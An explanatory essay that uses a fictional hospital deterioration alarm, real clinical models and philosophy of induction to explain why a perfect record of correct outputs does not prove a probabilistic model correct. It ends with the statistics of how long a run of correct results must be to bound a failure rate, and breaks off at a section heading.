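# Why a correct output record does not show that a probabilistic model is correct

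## What it means for a probabilistic model to be correct

A probabilistic model gives probabilities, or answers drawn from or ranked by probabilities, instead of answers derived from fixed rules. Weather services use such models to forecast rain, insurers to price life policies, and hospitals to identify patients who may soon get worse. The language models behind chatbots are also probabilistic. People usually judge a probabilistic model by its record, the set of past cases in which someone has compared its outputs with what turned out to be true. "Correct" has at least four common senses, and what a good record is evidence of depends on which sense is meant, since a model can be correct in one sense and badly wrong in another.

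Suppose a hospital has a model that takes a ward patient's vital signs, diagnoses and laboratory results and returns the probability that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Deterioration means death on the ward or transfer to intensive care. If the probability is 50% or more, the software pages a nurse. The hospital tests the model on 1,000 past patients, of whom 46 deteriorated. The model gave all 46 a probability above 50% and the other 954 a probability below 50%, so it was right about every patient.

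The model is fictional, but the setting is ordinary. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) used the same definition of deterioration on 362,926 hospital stays and found it in 4.6% of them. None of the six real models compared came near a perfect record. The best, a machine-learning model named eCART, raised an alarm at its high-risk threshold in 46,682 stays, and the patient deteriorated in 12,711 of those.

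### How developers fit and test a model

A programmer could write the hospital's alarm as a rule: page the nurse if the heart rate passes 130. A learned model comes about differently. As Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, describe the process, the developer supplies an untrained model, a set of training data and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm does the rest. The untrained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. At arbitrary starting values the formula turns a patient's chart into a meaningless probability. The algorithm computes that probability, *p*, for each patient in the training data, compares it with what happened to the patient, and shifts the parameters so as to lower a penalty. A common choice is the log loss:

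$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the patient deteriorated} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

If a patient went on to deteriorate, a predicted 70% probability of deterioration receives a penalty of 0.36, while a predicted 10% receives 2.30. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this penalty "strictly proper", meaning that the correct probabilities, and only those, give the best expected score. Fitting therefore moves a model towards the correct probabilities, as far as the formula and the training data allow.

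A low penalty on the training patients is not yet a test, because a flexible enough formula can reach one by fitting the quirks of those particular people. Developers therefore keep some cases back from training, usually drawn from the same source, and measure the finished model on them. This is the held-out test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what it measures and what it assumes. The test yields an average error over *n* cases,

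$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where *f* is the model, *x<sub>i</sub>* a patient's chart, *y<sub>i</sub>* what happened to the patient, and ℓ the error on that patient, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the hospital kept its 1,000 patients out of training, its result is 0/1,000. But the hospital wants to know a different quantity, the expected error *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], which is the average over all the patients that the same source could ever supply.

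The error measured on held-out patients is a sound estimate of the expected error if three conditions hold. The model must have been built without using those patients. They must be independent draws from a single distribution, which is how often each kind of case occurs in a given setting. Five admissions of one patient are not five independent cases, and neither are twenty infections from one outbreak on one ward. There must also be enough patients for the average error to settle near its long-run value. The estimate is for that distribution, so applying it to next year's patients assumes that they will come from the same one, which the test does not check.

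*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a toy example of how much accuracy depends on the distribution of cases. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%; another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, with roughly three dogs to every four cats, the figure would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but their figures differ because they tested the same model on different mixes of cases.

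### One patient, one outcome

Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient a 70% probability of deteriorating. Whether she deteriorates or stays well, the outcome does not show whether the forecast was correct, because a 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance that she stays well. Both outcomes are also compatible with a forecast of 40% or 90%. A single outcome can disprove a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. It otherwise provides very weak evidence for preferring one forecast to another. For example, deterioration is twice as probable under a forecast of 70% as under one of 35%, so if she deteriorates, that favours the higher figure by a factor of only two.

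The hospital also cannot run the same night again. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) starts from this problem, that nobody can measure an individual probability because each individual supplies at most one outcome. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) makes the more general point that inferring a whole distribution from one draw is close to impossible without strong assumptions.

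The outcomes for a group of patients can be evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Suppose the model gave each of 100 patients a 70% chance of deteriorating. If the forecasts are correct and the outcomes are independent, between 61 and 79 of the patients will deteriorate about 95% of the time. If only 40 deteriorate, the forecasts were too high for the group as a whole, but we cannot tell from the count which patients' forecasts were wrong.

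### Four senses of "correct"

In the plainest sense, a model is correct if its answers were right. The hospital's model is correct in this sense on all 1,000 patients. But the model produces probabilities, and the software turned them into answers by cutting them at 50%, which discards everything except which side of the line each patient fell on. A high but imperfect share of right answers can also be easy to achieve. With deterioration at 4.6%, software that never paged anyone would be right about 954 of the 1,000 patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of this case, in which a model puts every patient in the majority class and so has high accuracy but no clinical value.

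A model is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other probability it gives. Suppose the probabilities behind the hospital's perfect record were 60% for each of the 46 patients who deteriorated and 20% for each of the 954 who did not. Every answer would still be right, but the model would be poorly calibrated. If the 20% figure were calibrated, about 191 of the 954 patients would have deteriorated, but none did, and all 46 of the patients given 60% deteriorated. A doctor who relied on this model would frighten the families of 954 patients by telling them the chance of deterioration was one in five, a figure with no basis.

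*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison, on 2 million British patients, of two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well, but QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham's estimates were too high. At the usual treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham selected 206.

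A stricter standard requires the model's probabilities to match the process that produces the outcomes. For every possible chart *x*, the model's probability should equal P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the share who would deteriorate among an unlimited number of patients with exactly that chart. A model that meets this standard is also calibrated, as *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) proves, but a calibrated model may not meet it. Suppose the model gives 200 patients a 10% risk and 20 of them deteriorate, which is perfect calibration. If half of the 200 had recent abdominal surgery and 18 of the 20 deteriorations were in that half, the rate was 18% for the surgical patients and 2% for the rest, so 10% was far too low for the first group and five times too high for the second. Because calibration is an average, it guarantees nothing about any individual probability, as *Right Decisions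 from Wrong Predictions* (2020) states.

Splitting the 200 by surgery exposed the error, and one could keep splitting, by age or by kidney function, until each group held a single patient, leaving nothing to average. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, examines this reference-class problem and concludes that an individual's risk is always relative to the information one has chosen to use. Outcomes alone may not even settle whether the process is random. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is really 0 or 1. One could not tell the two worlds apart from any record of rain. In practice, one can show that a model fails to match the process by finding a large group on which its average prediction is off, but there is no corresponding way to show that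 it does match.

Even a model that matched the process would give many wrong answers. If a patient's true probability is 30%, the software will not page the nurse, although it should have for about three in ten such patients.

The remaining sense of "correct", and the one that matters most to the hospital, is whether the model is good enough for a given decision. Missing a dying patient is far worse than paging a nurse unnecessarily, so the hospital might prefer to page at 10% instead of 50%. At that threshold, it accepts up to nine false alarms for each true one. With the 60% and 20% probabilities above, the model that was perfect at the 50% threshold would now page a nurse for all 1,000 patients, so its pages would not help identify who is dying.

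The reverse also happens: a model can give many wrong answers and poorly calibrated probabilities and still be worth using. ADNEX, a real model, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues examine it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the often recommended line of 10%, ADNEX put 164 benign tumours above the line and 20 malignant ones below it, 184 wrong answers in all. Its probabilities also ran low, with 23% more malignant tumours than they implied. To judge its use, the guidance weighs the two kinds of error by what they cost, in a measure called net benefit:

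$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where *t* is the decision line. For ADNEX this comes to 414/894 − (164/894)(1/9), or 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would score 0.43 and for none 0. The margin over operating on everyone is thin at this line, but ADNEX came out ahead at every line from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians thought reasonable.

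Good probabilities do not guarantee good decisions. A patient in the last days of an incurable illness may have a true 80% probability of deteriorating but nothing to gain from intensive care, because the probability of an event does not measure the benefit of treating it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can stay well calibrated after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients. For example, its forecasts can be self-fulfilling if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast and those patients die as a result. Meteorologists have long made this distinction. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match the observations, from their value to the people who act on them.

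### Verification, validation and two kinds of mistake

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that a system meets a written specification (an exact statement of what it must do), from validation, which is checking that it serves its real purpose in its real setting. For the hospital's alarm, a specification might require the software to take temperatures in degrees Celsius, return a number between 0 and 1, and page a nurse within a minute whenever that number is 0.5 or more. An engineer can verify all of this without trying the alarm in the hospital. To validate the alarm, the engineer would need to find out whether nurses respond to the pages and whether fewer patients die, and an alarm that meets its specification may still fail on either count.

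Terminology differs between fields. Medical statisticians use "validation" for any measurement of a model's performance on patient data. Validation is internal if the patients come from the same population as the training data, and external if they come from another place, period or setting. Weather forecasters call the comparison of forecasts with outcomes "verification".

A fault in an ordinary program is a departure from its specification. If the alarm's code treats a Fahrenheit reading as Celsius, one test reveals the fault, and a programmer can find the line responsible, correct it and run the test again. But if the code meets its specification and the model gives a 20% risk to a patient who dies that night, there is no faulty line to find. All the parameters together produced the 20%, and, as Wiesbrock points out, nobody knows what the individual parameters mean, so nobody can adjust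 a few of them to remove this one mistake.

A forecast of 20% for a patient who then deteriorates may not be a mistake. About one in five patients given that forecast are expected to deteriorate, so whether it was an error depends on how the others fared. The hospital could add a statistical requirement, such as flagging at least 90% of the patients who deteriorate, but a single missed patient would not breach it. A complete specification would have to give the right probability for every possible chart, and a hospital that could write one would not need to train a model. Partial specifications are possible but hard to write well. Berghoff and colleagues, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, judge formal verification of trained systems to be at least extremely difficult.

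### Language models

A language model matches the same description. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the first and largest stage of training, developers fit the model with the log loss, using the next word in an existing document in place of the patient's outcome.

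The probabilities at this stage are about text. If the model gives a word 70%, calibration means that the word follows in about 70% of such passages, not that the finished sentence has a 70% chance of being true. If people often repeat an error in writing, a model that perfectly matched the process behind the text would repeat the error just as often. Its probabilities would be correct even though those answers were wrong. Later training changes this to some degree, because developers reward answers that people rate highly or that a program can check, and the probabilities then no longer describe ordinary text. Whether a model is fit for a decision also depends on how it is used. An error rate that is tolerable in a draft for a lawyer to check may be far too high in a message sent straight to a patient.

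## Why past success does not prove a model correct, and what it can support

The hospital reasons that if its model is correct, the model's answers will be right. The answers were right for all 1,000 patients, so the hospital concludes that the model is correct and can be trusted.

Logicians call this affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". The argument fails because Q may be true for some other reason. Suppose a writer promises to stay at home and work if it rains. A friend who finds her at her desk cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a fine day to meet a deadline. The hospital's perfect record could also have explanations other than a correct model. The patients may have been easy to judge, the model may have used signs of the nurses' worry, or somebody may have recorded the outcomes wrongly.

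The opposite inference is valid. If P guarantees Q, and Q is false, then P is false. A bad record can therefore refute a claim, even though a good record could not prove it. This inference is weaker for probabilistic models, because a correct model makes good results probable but does not guarantee them.

### Models of rock and water

The example of the writer and the rain comes from *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). Scientists were then using computer models of groundwater to predict whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place, notably at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and they often called these models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and colleagues take "verified" to mean "shown to be true", a much stronger sense than the engineer's "checked against a specification". They argue that nobody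 can verify a model of a natural system in that stronger sense.

A statement can be proved true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where everything relevant is known and fixed. A groundwater model is open. It needs a value for how easily water passes through the rock in each block of ground, and the blocks may be metres or kilometres across, but engineers usually measure much smaller samples at a few points. Those measurements also depend on assumptions. When the model's output matches the water levels in the wells, the match is therefore evidence for all the assumptions taken together, and two wrong ones may have cancelled out.

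Different models can also produce the same output. For example, geologists once thought that the similar animals of Africa and South America fitted two theories equally well, one that the continents had drifted apart and the other that a land bridge had joined them.

Some hydrologists tried to address such worries by tuning a model on half of their data and comparing it with the other half, which is close to a held-out test. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the comparison usually went badly and the modellers then tuned the model again, so the second half of the data became part of the tuning. The final fit showed only that they had adjusted the model until it matched the data. Machine-learning researchers run a similar risk. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that most research on neural networks has relied on a few popular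 datasets, and that a developer who has read about results on a test set may already have been influenced by that test set.

Observations cannot prove any general claim about nature, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so the logical argument does not count against models in particular. Newton's laws passed two centuries of tests before physicists found conditions in which they fail. More damaging evidence came from hydrologists who checked the predictions of "validated" models years later. A 1992 review covered a small sample of five such audits. All five models had looked sound, but none had predicted the future accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, and several had tuned their models on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

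Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations can confirm a model, but only partially and by degrees. They expect the same to hold for many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

### Five assumptions that would repair the argument

The hospital can rescue its argument by weakening the conclusion and adding premises. The weaker conclusion is that the model's answers will go on being about as good as they have been, which is what the hospital needs to know anyway. To reach it, the hospital must assume that:

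1. The record is long enough. A model that is wrong about one patient in twenty still has a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right.
2. The record would have exposed a bad model. A high share of right answers is not enough, as the software that never pages anyone shows.
3. No rival model fits the record equally well and acts differently on new patients. If there is one, training may have produced it, and the hospital could not tell from the record.
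4. Future patients resemble past ones in whatever ways affect the model's answers.
5. The recorded outcomes are true and are the ones that matter. A transfer to intensive care, for example, depends on whether a bed was free as well as on how ill the patient was.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A record of a million patients is no help if its outcomes are wrong, or if they are right but next year's patients are different.

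### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume explained why neither logic alone nor experience can establish that the future will resemble the past. There is no contradiction in supposing that things will change overnight, so logic does not rule it out. Pointing out that the future has always resembled the past does not help, because any argument from past experience to the future already relies on that assumption. A hospital manager who argues that this year's test will predict next year's performance because last year's test predicted this year's is making the same circular argument.

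In 1954 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty. Even if the future is sure to resemble the past, we still need to know in which respect. Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". With 2030 as the cut-off date, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence perfectly fits both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the emeralds that miners first dig up in 2031 will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

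"Grue" seems like a cheat because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone brought up to speak of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

A second model could give the same answers as the hospital's model for every patient admitted before midnight tonight and the opposite answers for everyone admitted later. Everyone would rightly reject it, but they would need a reason other than its record, which is as perfect as that of the hospital's model.

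Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version in arithmetic. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. It has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What will it return for 0? Most people would guess 0, from the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*. But the rule

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

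with the arithmetic starting again from 0 after 18, like hours on a clock, fits the same three observations and gives 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

The two rules belong to families of equal size, so family size gives no reason to prefer the first. The first is one of the 361 straight lines possible here, and the second is one of the 361 cubics that share its two leading terms. The family of cubics looks contrived, as "grue" did, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the two cases are formally symmetric once one sets aside the intuition that straight lines are more natural.

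### No free lunch

In the 1990s the American computer scientist David Wolpert formalized this kind of worry in a set of theorems. A small example shows how they work. Suppose there are only three types of patient, A, B and C, and every patient of a given type has the same outcome, either deteriorating (1) or staying well (0). That allows eight possible worlds. A learning algorithm takes the outcomes for A and B and predicts the outcome for C. One algorithm, the copier, predicts that C will have the same outcome as B. Another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite.

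| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Copier's guess for C | Contrarian's guess for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |

Each algorithm predicts C correctly in four of the eight worlds, and so would any other algorithm. Once the outcomes of A and B are known, two worlds remain possible, one for each outcome of C, and any guess is right in exactly one of them. If all eight worlds are equally likely, every algorithm has a 50% chance of being right about C. The general theorem is that every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the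 cases.

Developers often choose among candidate models by taking the one that did best on held-out cases. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with deliberately taking the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two methods perform equally well. Without some assumption about the world, then, a better record is no reason to prefer one model to another.

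The weak point is the premise that all the worlds are equally likely. In the table, this amounts to tossing a separate coin for each type of patient, and seeing how two coins land doesn't help anyone predict a third. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that Wolpert in effect assumes that learning is impossible and gives no good reason for the assumption. In the 2020 paper, Wolpert describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and says he does not hold it as a belief. On his account, the theorems show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is assuming that some worlds are more likely than others, and needs to justify that assumption.

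A weaker result still holds despite the objection. Any fixed rule that predicts from data alone does badly in some possible worlds where another rule does well. So every such rule has a built-in preference for some patterns over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

Experience cannot tell us which bias to have unless we assume that future data will resemble past data, which is the circularity Hume identified. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets, unlike sequences of coin tosses, have low Kolmogorov complexity, which means that a short computer program could reproduce them. But that finding covers only the datasets people have already collected. Ebtekar and colleagues show by the same kind of counting that someone who had completely solved any number of past learning problems still could not rule out any possible answer to the next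 one.

They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population carries one of the possible functions from the earlier puzzle, with every function equally common. A number appears each day, and only the creatures whose functions return that number survive. After three days, all the survivors have been right three times out of three, but on the fourth day only one in 19 of them is right, which is the rate expected by chance. Selecting for a good record does not improve the survivors' predictions because the starting population favoured no pattern over any other.

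### Guarantees relative to a class of models

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every fixed rule has a bias, but they deny that this leaves all learning methods equally unjustified. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate models that the user chooses, and the user's assumptions about the world go into that choice. Consider the method of picking, from a finite class *F*, the candidate that made the fewest errors on *n* training cases. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then on average over possible training sets, the error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best candidate in the class by at most

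$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidates and 1,000 patients, this is about 8 percentage points. By the same mathematics, picking the candidate with the most errors leads towards the worst candidate in the class. Picking the one with the fewest errors is therefore provably better, relative to the class.

The guarantee is useful only if the class contains a good model. If the best of the million candidates is wrong about 40% of patients, the guarantee is that the model the hospital gets will be wrong about no more than 48%, on average. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that a method can be justified relative to a class of models, but that no class has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that the method is much harder to separate from the class in deep neural networks, so their reply applies least well to the models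 that people most want to justify.

Wolpert raises a different objection. The guarantee takes the truth as given and averages over all the datasets the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has one dataset and wants to know the truth. To infer the truth from that dataset, it would need to say how likely each possible truth was before it saw the data. Schools of statistics have long disagreed about this, but neither side claims that the guarantee holds without the assumption about how the cases were drawn.

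Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow an idea from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha that is more useful to the hospital. Sober argues that every inference from experience relies on some premise, but that they don't all rely on the same one, whereas Hume supposed they all rely on the premise that nature is uniform. The hospital's inference relies on the laboratory continuing to measure potassium in the same way and the emergency department continuing to admit the same sorts of patient. Those premises rest on further experience, so the philosophical regress continues, but the hospital can call the laboratory to check whether its method has changed.

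### How much a record should raise confidence

Once proof is out of reach, what remains is degrees of support. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate them. For two rival hypotheses *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> about the model,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{record})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{record} \mid H_2)}.$$

A record favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the record is more probable under the first. If it is equally probable under both, then however impressive it looks, it does not change their relative probability.

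Suppose the hospital considers three possibilities. The model may work from real signs of illness and be right for 99% of patients anywhere. It may instead use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not related to it in the way the task requires. It might respond to how often nurses took a patient's blood pressure, since nurses check more often when they are worried. It would then be right for 99% of patients at this hospital, but only 70% at a hospital where machines take the readings every hour. Or the model may be mediocre and right for 90% of patients anywhere. The hospital first gives each possibility a probability of one third. It then tests the model on 100 of its own patients, half of whom deteriorated, and the model gets all of them right. Finally, it tests the model on 20 similar patients from the other hospital, and the model gets those right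 too.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After 100 right at this hospital | After 20 more right at the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs of illness | 33.3% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Shortcut | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Mediocre | 33.3% | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The first 100 patients almost rule out the mediocre model but do not distinguish between the other two. Testing another 10,000 patients at the same hospital would not distinguish between them either. The 20 patients from elsewhere do, because a model using the shortcut would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of getting them all right. This is why Oreskes and colleagues emphasize the diversity of confirming observations as well as their number.

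The calculation depends on which hypotheses are listed. The hospital's final 99.9% is a share of the probability divided among the three possibilities that somebody thought of, and a fourth that fitted both sets of results would also have remained plausible. Scorzato objects to Bayesian estimates of error in general on these grounds, because they can compare the models within a class but cannot justify the choice of the class. The calculation also depends on a judgement about the starting probabilities. Today's tests cannot rule out the model that reverses all its answers at midnight, so only a tiny starting probability keeps its final probability low.

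The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed an alternative that does not use starting probabilities. On her account, a result is good evidence for a claim if the claim has passed a severe test. This requires that the result agree with the claim and that the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. The 100 patients at the hospital were a severe test of the claim that the model is right about more than 90% of such patients there, but they did not test whether it uses real signs of illness, because a model using the shortcut was just as likely to get them all right.

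Severity also explains what was wrong with the hydrologists' second round of tuning. They were going to adjust the model until it fitted, so it would have fitted whether or not it was sound. But judging severity requires working out what the test would have shown if the claim were false. That takes a list of the ways the claim could be false, and a severe test for one kind of error may be useless for another.

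### Reliability without understanding

Reliabilism, a school of philosophy, holds that people need not understand how a model works before relying on it. Its best-known advocate, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, argued that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In one of Goldman's examples, a good cup of espresso makes it more probable that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if the cup was a lucky one from a bad machine.

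Durán and Formanek apply this to computers in *Grounds for trust* (2019). No human could follow every step of a large simulation, so if justification required that, nobody could be justified in believing the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process. They name four sources of evidence that it is: verification and validation, checks that differently built models agree, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the methods, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to have reasons for trusting these sources. They admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

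Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this view to machine learning and states that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs, not merely a track record. The main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On a set of more than 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check that the network was not just memorising, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. That was a reasonably severe test for one kind of error. Durán is a leading defender of relying on opaque models, but still concludes that a good score is not enough. Nobody is justified by the network's output in believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality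 depends on laws and social circumstances that the model does not include.

Durán adds that a model may be reliable only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for cancer diagnosis and treatment, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving a user "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) treats how to evaluate an opaque method in a given setting as a separate question that reliabilism leaves open.

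The view is most persuasive in medicine, where people routinely rely on treatments that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Relying on explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. If careful testing is a better guide than theory for drugs and operations, it may be a better guide for models too.

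The comparison with aspirin is limited because a tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs can change whenever a hospital changes how it keeps records. Anyone who relies on a tested black box has to assume that the tests covered the conditions in which it is used and would have exposed any important failures, because there is no other way to find those failures in advance.

### The case for models that people can read

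Scorzato argues that even impressive predictions are never enough on their own to justify trusting a model. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and for any given prediction, some of them will make it. Scorzato therefore proposes a criterion besides accuracy for choosing among them: simplicity, measured by how much must be assumed to reproduce a model's outputs. A physical theory may need only a few equations, but nobody knows which details of a deep neural network's training matter, so its assumptions have to include billions of parameters. Judging a model's reliability requires comparing it with the serious alternatives, which are very hard to identify when there are so many assumptions.

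Scorzato does not require anyone to follow a computation step by step, a requirement that would rule out most of modern science. Scorzato also exempts models whose outputs people check by other means, such as a model that suggests new drugs for a laboratory to test. The hospital's alarm does not qualify for this exemption, because the patient might die before anyone could check a reassuring answer.

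This position must also assume that simpler models are more trustworthy when the evidence is equal. Scorzato answers the objection that the measure of simplicity depends on the language used by requiring a model's assumptions to connect to measurable things. That makes simplicity better defined, but it does not show that simpler models are more often right. Oreskes and colleagues, who share Scorzato's doubts about successful predictions, call the preference for simplicity a metaphysical assumption with little evidence for it.

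Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, contrary to common belief, a model people can read need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The extra factors also add risk, because if clerks mistype 1% of entries, most people's forms will contain at least one error.

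Reading a model can also improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Performance improved much more when people could see what a model was doing, because they found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin thinks that explaining a black box afterwards is no substitute for a model people can read, since an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

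Rudin's case is strongest where a readable model of equal accuracy exists, and Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. But nobody has a three-rule model that can translate a letter or write a program. Some authors have called it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer readable medical models when a black box is more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. That preference can affect patients, because an accurate alarm does not help them if nurses ignore it.

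Suppose the hospital also has a one-page scoring rule, which missed five more deteriorating patients in every thousand than the black box in the same tests. If the hospital chooses the black box, it assumes that its tests would have revealed any failure serious enough to cancel that advantage. If it chooses the scoring rule, it assumes that its doctors will catch enough mistakes by reading the rule to make up for those five patients.

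## What a run of correct results says about the failure rate

The hospital needs a longer record to rule out a rarer failure. The required length is easy to calculate if we accept the argument's other assumptions, which are that the 1,000 patients are independent draws from the same source as next year's patients and that the recorded outcomes are true.

Suppose the model is wrong about a share *p* of such patients. It then has a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of being right about *n* patients in a row. A model that is wrong about 1% of patients has a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 right, so the hospital can dismiss that possibility. A model that is wrong about 0.1% has a 37% chance, so the hospital cannot dismiss that one. By convention, statisticians dismiss a failure rate if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>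 = 0.05, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model answers correctly for n patients in a row, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 patients, the limit is 0.3%. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the model would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

The "95% confidence" in this limit means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of this record. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% is a different quantity, which also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test.

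The 0.3% limit covers mistakes of every kind, but the hospital cares most about missed deteriorations, and only 46 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated. With *n* = 46, the limit is 6.3%, so the perfect record is compatible with a model that misses one in 16 deteriorating patients. To show that the model misses at most one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 deteriorating patients without a miss. At a rate of 4.6%, it would have to test about 65,000 patients to find that many.

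A single mistake raises the limit by more than half, from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The test can also fail a good model. A model with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed one in 10,000, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 cases and so failing the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

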